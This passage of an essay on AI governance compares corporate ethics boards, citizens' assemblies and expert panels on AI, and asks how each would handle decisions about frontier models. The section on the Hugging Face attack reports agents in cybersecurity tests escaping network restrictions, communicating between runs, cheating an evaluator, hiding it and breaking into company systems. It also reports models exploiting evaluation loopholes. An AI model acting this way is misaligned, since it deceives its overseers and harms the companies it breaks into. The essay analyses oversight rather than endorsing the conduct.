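| Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (2019) | 8, including computer scientists, a philosopher, a former diplomat and the head of a think tank | Four meetings a year and a published summary |
| Axon's AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board (until 2022) | 11, including academics, police officials and civil liberties advocates | Advice on products and published reports |
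| Meta's Oversight Board | 22, including lawyers, journalists and former politicians | Binding rulings on individual posts, and non-binding advice on policy |
| OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI (2025) | 8 specialists in mental health, child development and technology | Advice only |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (2023) | 5 at first, from AI safety, security, public policy and charity work | Choosing some of the company's directors, eventually a majority |

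Google closed its council about a week after announcing it, before it had met. Employees had petitioned the company to remove a think tank president from the council because of her views on transgender people, and some also objected to a member who headed a drone company. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Objections to particular members ended the council, but they concerned politics rather than the share of experts.

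Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, followed its board's advice in 2019 and agreed not to put face recognition on the cameras. In 2022 a majority of the board opposed even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a gunman then killed 19 children at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced, without first consulting the board, that it planned to put such drones in schools. Nine of the eleven members publicly resigned, and the company paused the project at about the same time. It later set up a different council, which gives feedback on racial equity for a limited number of products.

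Meta's board has real power over individual posts and accounts, but much less over the company's general rules. In May 2021 it upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but ruled that Meta could not leave the penalty indefinite, and Meta then set it at two years. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board later complained that the company had acted hastily and outside its normal procedure.

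OpenAI announced its council in October 2025 and said the company remained responsible for its own decisions. The same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT would allow erotic content for verified adults from December. Council members objected to the plan, and OpenAI postponed the launch more than once. But the company had also said it needed a better way to check users' ages, so the delays are not good evidence that the council had much influence.

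Anthropic's trust appoints directors who vote on the company's decisions, so it is not really an advisory body whose advice the company can accept or refuse. Its trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and choose their own successors. In 2024 they chose their first director, Jay Kreps, the head of a data software company. The trust has more power over company strategy than the other four bodies do, but outsiders cannot easily see whether it has changed a decision about a model. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

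None of the five reserved seats for ordinary users or chose members by lottery, though Meta has separately run forums for its users. Some members were laypeople in the subject they oversaw. The think tank president and the diplomat had no training in AI, and neither did most of Anthropic's first trustees. But they were all prominent people whom the company or its trustees had selected, so these cases cannot show how a lay majority would have behaved.

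### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues list five choices that a company has to make and reason through the likely effects of each, which makes their paper a useful checklist for examining the cases. They wrote before OpenAI and Anthropic set up their bodies, and they did not measure whether any ethics board reduces risk.

A board could advise the company's directors, review model releases, help assess risks, check how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles, or receive whistleblower reports. Axon's board had a broad enough role, since it reviewed products and wrote about them, but it had no right to see every product before it was announced. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's council had the same weakness, because the company decided what to do with the council's views.

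Members of an internal board can get information more easily, but management can dissolve the board and may punish members who object. An external board can be a separate legal entity with a contract that makes its decisions enforceable. Meta went furthest in this direction. It funds a trust and appoints the trustees, and the trust funds and manages the company that contracts with the board's members. Google's council was also external, but Google could close it at will, so being outside the company gave its members little protection.

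Schuett and colleagues think the first appointments matter most, and they favour a special committee to make them. They advise letting the board choose later members itself and never removing anyone for the substance of a decision. Google's failure fits their advice about first appointments. But Axon's directors also appointed members directly, and that board worked for three years, so a careful company may manage without a special committee. Their rule against such removals looks sound after ACIP, where the secretary could replace every member in a single day.

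They want a mix of technical, ethical and legal expertise, and members from groups that AI systems have harmed. They do not consider a lay majority. They also expect senior people to have more influence, especially on a board that can only advise, because managers take them more seriously. If so, lay members would be at a disadvantage on most company boards, and a company that wanted to hear them would have to give them formal powers to compensate.

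A board has to settle who votes, how large a majority it needs, how many members must be present and whether its decisions bind the company. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum can bias a board towards doing nothing. ACIP, for example, has been unable to recommend any vaccine since March 2026 because it lacks a quorum.

They add that a board's "binding" power is limited, because a company that breaks its contract with the board faces at worst a claim for damages. A board without legal force can still publish its views, and its members can resign. Members of Axon's board did both. But members can resign only once, and the company is then free to appoint a more agreeable board.

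Members need time, money and information. Axon's board had two official meetings a year, and members received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting. Meta's board had an annual budget of $20 million, and members worked part-time for a reported six-figure salary. Meta pays the trust that funds the board several years in advance, so it cannot easily threaten that funding over a single ruling. Even a well-funded board can lack information, because a company can withhold documents, delay them or bury the important page in a long report. Schuett and colleagues suggest that members build relationships with trusted employees and cross-check what management gives them.

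The checklist is more useful for understanding how a company can weaken a board than why it would choose a strong one. Schuett and colleagues expect most companies to resist binding powers, and only one of the five bodies can overrule its company directly. They also call appointing the right people crucial, which is in tension with the view that membership hardly matters. The cases are few, and failures like Google's attract more attention than boards that do their job, so the cases show what can go wrong but not how often.

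### What the mix still changes

Comparisons with the same appointer and powers show how much membership itself matters. FDA drug panels come closest to this, since the same agency appoints all members, asks them the same question and gives each one vote. Consumer and patient representatives still voted differently from experts on the same drug, so the mix does affect votes, though the effects of consumer and patient representatives nearly cancel out.

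The effect was much larger at ACIP. The committee's legal role stayed the same and the health secretary still appointed its members, but its advice changed sharply when the members were replaced. This is strong evidence that membership matters but weak evidence about expertise, because the new members differed from the old ones in their opinions as well as their qualifications. Laypeople chosen by lottery and briefed by the CDC's own scientists might well have left the vaccine schedule unchanged.

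Axon's board had much the same members and powers from 2019 to 2022, but the company followed its advice in one case and announced the school drones against its advice in another. The most likely reason is that Axon wanted to do what the board opposed more in one case than in the other. Choosing better members would probably not have changed this, but requiring Axon to wait for the board's answer might have.

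An invented example lets us compare the size of these effects. Suppose an agency faces twelve hard factual questions a year, would be right about 75% of them on its own, and always follows its advisory panel. With the figures used earlier to illustrate the Condorcet jury theorem, the majority on a panel of eleven independent experts is right 92% of the time, and the majority on a panel of six laypeople and five experts is right about 79% of the time.

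| Arrangement | Right answers out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Agency decides alone | 9.0 |
| Panel chosen to agree with the agency on all 12 questions | 9.0 |
| Expert panel on 7 questions, agency alone on 5 | 10.2 |
| Panel with a lay majority on all 12 questions | 9.5 |
| Expert panel on all 12 questions | 11.0 |

Of the changes in the table, handpicking the members does the most harm, because it removes the whole benefit of consulting the panel, whatever the members' training. Holding fewer meetings does less harm than replacing the expert panel with one that has a lay majority. If the experts tended to make the same mistakes, the gap between those two panels would shrink. So the mix of experts and laypeople can matter a good deal on factual questions, but only if the panel is independent. The table does not apply to questions about acceptable risk.

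Membership also affects which powers a body can use. Well-known specialists can embarrass a company by resigning together, as nine of Axon's advisers did. An unknown citizen's resignation would have less effect, though an assembly of a hundred people that publicly rejected a company's plan might have more. Citizens drawn by lot are harder to handpick, but they usually disperse when their report is finished, leaving nobody to object if the company ignores it. A body that combined standing expert members with a lay panel, drawn by lot and reconvened to review the company's response, would be harder both to handpick and to ignore.

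A rule about who may sit on a body can also restrain the person who appoints it. Murphy could intervene over ACIP partly because its charter set membership requirements that he could compare with the members' careers. The charter of a body that advises on frontier AI could require a minimum number of members who have tested such models, bar members with current ties to the developer under review, and fill lay seats by lottery. A court, a parliamentary committee or a journalist could check each requirement. A minister or company could still ignore the advice, but would find it much harder to get the advice they wanted by choosing the members.

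## What citizens' panels and expert panels have advised on AI

Several citizens' panels and expert panels have advised on AI, but comparing their work is difficult because the organisers asked them different questions. They mostly asked citizens how people should use AI, and scientists what it can do and what might go wrong. Hardly anyone asked either group when a company should hold back a dangerous model.

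### Citizens' panels since 2023

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. That week Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for a public say in how institutions use data, ran a People's Panel on AI with 11 members from across England. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports that the members questioned experts, went to fringe events and followed news from the summit. Their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI in which citizens would take part. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (Connected by Data, 2023) reports that they also discussed AI in critical roles, such as judges and jurors, and wanted future public involvement to cover values as well as technology.

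The organisers arranged an independent evaluation, which was sensible for a campaign group running its own panel. But an evaluator can only assess the process, and 11 people are too few to represent a country. If one person in ten in England had a particular worry about AI, there would be a 31% chance that nobody on the panel shared it.

With 40 members, that chance falls to about 1.5%. The EPFL AI Center, part of a federal university in Lausanne, ran an assembly of that size with the University of Geneva in November 2025. According to the center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered a survey, 177 offered to give up four days, about 2.5% of those invited. The organisers then drew 40 of these volunteers by a weighted lottery, so that the group would resemble the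 population in age, sex, education and political views.

The members spent one weekend hearing speakers and choosing subjects, and another narrowing eight subjects to five and writing proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, long-term money for research, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit good practice. (The organisers count 20 proposals, though their English translation lists 19.)

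Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses a different method, the Deliberative Poll. Researchers survey a sample of the public, then survey the same people again after they have received balanced briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about matters such as jobs, health care and housing.

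The lab compared the participants with control groups of 273 and 67 people. This design is stronger than the Swiss one because it helps separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of that month's news. But the Colorado groups are small. If opinion was evenly split in both, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 18 percentage points between them, compared with about 9 in the national groups.

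A month later the lab ran a forum on AI agents (systems that act for a user, for example by booking a trip) with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from the United States and India, were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to these if users had safeguards, such as approving an action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

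The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* covers a forum on chatbots with 1,545 people in four countries, and the lab's *AI Wearables* covers one on wearable devices with 550 people in two countries. Meta had already worked with the lab on other products.

### Scientific panels and the EU's two bodies

The British government also announced an international scientific report at the 2023 summit and commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it, according to its *International AI Safety Report* notice. More than 30 people wrote the second edition, published in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Their reviewers included nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, about 30 civil society groups and 18 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers had full control of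 the text and made no specific policy recommendations.

The UN General Assembly created its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and the other members include a philosopher and a researcher on children's use of media. Some members would therefore count as laypeople on a question about testing frontier models, but the panel has to cover every non-military effect of AI, and these members are experts on some of those effects, such as the effects on children and the news.

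The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded in its preliminary report that AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. The panel first met in March 2026 and published the report four months later. The General Assembly wanted the panel's findings to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 created two standing bodies, a scientific panel of specialists and an advisory forum of companies, academics and civil society groups. The European Commission sought 60 members for the panel in 2025, and the Act requires them to be independent of AI developers. Panel members can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The forum gives opinions when the Commission or the member states' representatives ask for them. Neither body has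 seats for citizens chosen by lottery.

| Body | Members | Subject | Time | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI (2023) | 11 people from across England | AI in general | One week | A global governing body that includes citizens |
| Swiss assembly (2025) | 40 residents chosen by weighted lottery | AI in general | Four days | A federal AI office, an audit body, help for workers |
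| US national deliberation (2025) | 202 people nationally, 52 in Colorado | Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms | One Deliberative Poll | Opinions on that law |
| Industry forum on agents (2025) | 503 people in the US and India | How to use AI agents | One Deliberative Poll | Low-risk tasks, with safeguards for risky ones |
| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Over 30 writers, many reviewers | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | About a year | Findings only |
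| UN scientific panel (2026) | 40 experts | Non-military effects of AI | Four months to first report | Findings, with a warning that safeguards are falling behind |
| EU scientific panel | Independent experts | General-purpose models | Standing | Alerts about particular models |
| EU advisory forum | Companies, academics, civil society | Applying the AI Act | Standing | Opinions on request |

### Five decisions about frontier AI

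Overseers of frontier AI have to decide when to withhold a model from release, how much risk to accept, what access outside evaluators need, which incidents developers must report, and when to pause development. For each decision, the table below shows the panel advice that comes closest to addressing it.

| Decision | Closest lay advice | Closest expert advice |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold a model | Limit AI's power to decide by itself (Swiss assembly) | Developers set their own limits, and nobody outside verifies them (UN panel) |
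| Acceptable risk | Users approve risky actions first (industry forum) | None |
| Evaluators' access | An independent audit body, powers unspecified (Swiss assembly) | Access to a model's internal activity (UN panel) |
| Incidents to report | None | Existing reporting schemes, without a list of incidents (UN panel) |
| Pause | None | None |

Two of the lay exercises are missing from the table. The People's Panel would in effect have left all five decisions to the global body it wanted. The national deliberation covered only Colorado's law, which regulates predictive algorithms and contains little about generative AI.

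Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain danger thresholds, but the UN panel notes that each company defines its own thresholds, with no standard test or outside verification. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 although their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies added safeguards instead of waiting. The scientists had agreed not to recommend policy, so they left others to judge whether that was good enough. The Swiss members did take a position. They wanted to limit how much AI can decide by itself, but an inspector could not apply that limit without knowing which decisions they meant.

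The industry forum's advice on acceptable risk is the most practical lay advice. A bank could follow it by letting an agent prepare a transfer and asking the customer to confirm it. But this protects only the person giving the approval. It would not stop someone from using an agent to break into a hospital's computers, because that person would approve every step.

The UN panel's most useful advice was on evaluators' access. Ordinary users of a closed model can only send it text and read the reply. One promising way to check whether a model is being honest is to train a simple program on its internal activity while it answers, which outsiders can do only if the developer gives them deeper access. An official could require that access in a contract. The Swiss members wanted an independent audit body but did not say what it could inspect.

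The UN panel pointed to several schemes for reporting incidents, including public databases and an EU duty on providers of high-risk systems. The EU's AI Act is more specific about which incidents count, and treats one as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition depends on harm, so it could miss an AI agent that escapes from a test and stops before doing any damage. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses as well as crashes, because near misses are more common and often have the same causes.

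None of the panels advised on when to pause. The Swiss members thought AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", but they urged politicians to act sooner.

The AI Act comes closest to setting out a procedure for withholding a model. After an alert from the scientific panel, the Commission can evaluate the model, request access that may include source code, and if necessary require the developer to restrict or recall it. But legislators created these powers, and the panel can only prompt the Commission to use them. The Commission still has to decide how serious a risk must be to justify action.

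### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in 2026 is a rough test of whether any of this advice would have helped. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes how agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions between May and July. They communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and no human directed the individual steps.

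In February, about three months before the incident began, Bengio and colleagues warned that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They identified the right kind of behaviour, but their main worry was that testers would miss a model's dangerous abilities. In this case, the test itself caused the harm.

The Swiss members had asked for limits on AI's autonomy and a stronger police response to cybercrime that AI makes worse. They seem to have had human criminals in mind. Their advice would have given a government a reason to restrict agents, but it didn't specify which agents or how. The citizens' request was more useful for deciding whether to allow agents at all, while the experts' warning was more useful for running tests.

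The account of the incident by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has also been controversial. In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

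Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects the companies' legal liability. They also complain that the panel's work is opaque. Their first objection is partly unfair, because the panel did mention the security lapse, and one of its members, Qinghua Lu, called for safeguards on the system around the AI as well as on the AI itself. But the press release does not mention liability law, and the panel's preliminary report mentions it only briefly.

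Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had made a similar complaint about the preliminary report, arguing that its definition of AI as systems that perceive, learn and act leaves out the people who build them. The Swiss members, by contrast, held companies responsible and proposed a tax on providers. The report's definition is a small example of what Wynne feared, that specialists would define a problem in their own terms before anyone else had a say.

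### Secrecy, speed and technical detail

A lay assembly cannot safely see everything a developer knows about a dangerous model, but expert panels have not seen much of it either. The UN panel observed that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the results developers choose to share. Its brief on the Hugging Face attack relied on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, and wider research. Bengio and colleagues had the developers among their reviewers, which may have brought in some private knowledge but also gave the companies an early chance to dispute the findings. Without a legal right to see confidential evidence, experts depend on the companies much as citizens do.

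AI also changes faster than most panels can report. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times longer between annual reports. The preliminary report gave 45% as the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, up from 8% sixteen months earlier. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 74% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, but that model used tools, so the scores may not be comparable.

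The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI tries to give timely advice by publishing short briefs between its annual reports. Its brief on the Hugging Face attack appeared about two months after the events, soon enough for governments to use it in deciding how to respond. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report will feed into a UN meeting in May 2027.

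Citizens' panels have more trouble keeping up because organizers must first recruit members and teach them the subject. The Stanford participants discussed a Colorado law that the state had already postponed from February to June 2026, according to Government Technology. By early 2026, a working group set up by the governor had proposed replacing it, according to CAID, which tracks state AI laws. The participants' views on who should answer for an algorithm's mistakes probably stayed relevant longer than the law's text, since lay advice about values goes out of date more slowly than a benchmark score.

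The largest gap in the Swiss proposals concerns keeping AI under control, which they mention only in the preamble. Technical detail may explain this gap. In the survey before the assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59% for job losses. About 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI as a priority. Yet the assembly devoted one of its five subjects to work and none to controlling AI.

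Members who know how training courses and unemployment insurance work can write a proposal about them after a few days, but few people could write one about testing a frontier model. The speakers may also have steered the assembly. The opening lecture covered the history of AI, how it works, the data and energy it needs, open models and Swiss projects. A talk on loss of control might have led to a different proposal. Giving that extra talk to half of a future assembly could help separate the speakers' influence from the effect of members' prior knowledge.

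Expert panels manage their workload by narrowing their subject. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* to concentrate on emerging risks, and left those subjects partly to the UN panel. The Swiss members gave prominence to copyright and data protection, and 68% of the survey's respondents had named personal data as a top priority. A government that consulted only the report would learn a good deal about biological weapons but little about the risks its citizens mention first.

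### Who asked the question

According to Meta, the industry forum's guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both start from the premise that companies will sell agents. Participants could argue in the discussion for delaying the products by a year, but neither question was about delay. Researchers and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance, which protects against slanted answers but does little about the choice of questions. In their accounts of the forum, neither Stanford nor Meta names a product that a company changed because of it.

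Governments limited the scientists in a similar way when they asked for findings without recommendations. One advantage was that members from the United States, China and Russia could all sign the UN panel's report, though they might not have agreed on when to pause. But the panel did not apply the rule strictly. It said that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer chatbots, and argued that a complete ban on children using generative AI would cut them off from useful applications. Its members were evidently willing to give advice on these subjects, where they could agree.

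Both kinds of body also made suggestions that suited their hosts. The UN panel called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. Members of the Swiss assembly proposed lasting funding for AI research, citing as examples EPFL, whose AI centre ran the assembly, and Apertus, an open model that EPFL helped to build. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center had given the opening lecture, which covered Swiss projects. France's climate convention had recommended a larger role for the council that hosted it.

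None of this shows that the hosts planted the ideas. Before the assembly met, 57% of the Swiss survey's respondents trusted universities and research institutes to handle AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies, so members might well have wanted to fund universities whoever had invited them. Members also rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. But a government would be wise to give less weight to a panel's advice when it favours the panel's host, whether the members are experts or laypeople.

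### Calls for a standing assembly

Members of both general citizens' panels wanted the public to stay involved. The Swiss participants proposed that politicians, experts and citizens jointly check how the government carries out its AI strategy, through commissions, audits or further assemblies. Landemore, Sorota and Tang had proposed a global assembly in 2023. Xiyue's plan comes closest to giving the public a permanent role, because somebody must remain to check whether institutions kept to an assembly's limits. Stanford and its partners have moved towards a regular event, with another industry forum planned for 2026 with more companies.

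Supporters can point out that a standing assembly would already exist when an incident happened, so organisers would not need to spend months sending out letters. Members who had studied one model would also understand the next one sooner. On FDA panels, members who had attended more meetings were more willing to vote against a device.

Several objections are serious. Besides the slowness and lack of technical knowledge that Xiyue concedes, a standing body would lose part of the protection that a lottery gives, because companies would have time to find out who the members are and build relationships with them. Rotation would help, but each new group of members would have to learn the subject from the start.

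Recruitment would probably get harder too. Only about one in forty of the people the Swiss organisers contacted volunteered for even four days. The volunteers were more likely than other survey respondents to be university graduates (49% against 44%) and less likely to be strongly right-wing. The weighted lottery overcorrected the education gap, and 37.5% of the final members were graduates. But a lottery can only correct for characteristics the organisers measure, and people willing to discuss AI every month for two years may be unusual in ways no questionnaire would reveal.

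A global assembly of 100 members would also be too small to include someone from each of the UN's 193 member states, and it would need interpreters and briefings in dozens of languages. The UN panel reports that 118 countries, most of them poorer ones, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Their citizens therefore arguably have the strongest claim to seats, but they would be the most expensive to include.

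Some people doubt that a permanent body can stay independent of the governments that use it. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, raises this concern about scientists in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argues that governments need advice that takes account of politics, scientists need freedom from political influence, and institutions that fail to balance the two lose their authority. A standing citizens' assembly would face the same pressure with less prestige to help it resist. Elected politicians could also fairly object that nobody voted for its members, and Irish ministers have shown that a government can use an assembly to put off dealing with a difficult subject.

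The German-speaking region of Belgium has a system that addresses some of these objections. Since 2019 its parliament has had a permanent citizens' council, drawn by lot, which chooses subjects for separate one-off assemblies and follows up on their recommendations. A similar small council for AI could learn the subject, decide what to ask and press for replies to the recommendations, while a new assembly answered each question. Companies would then have little time to influence the assembly members, and no single sponsor would write the questions.

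It is still unclear whether such a body could give precise advice on frontier AI. Stanford's Deliberative Poll would be a fairly cheap way to find out. Organisers could put the five decisions to participants and use a control group to measure how much the briefing and discussion changed people's answers.
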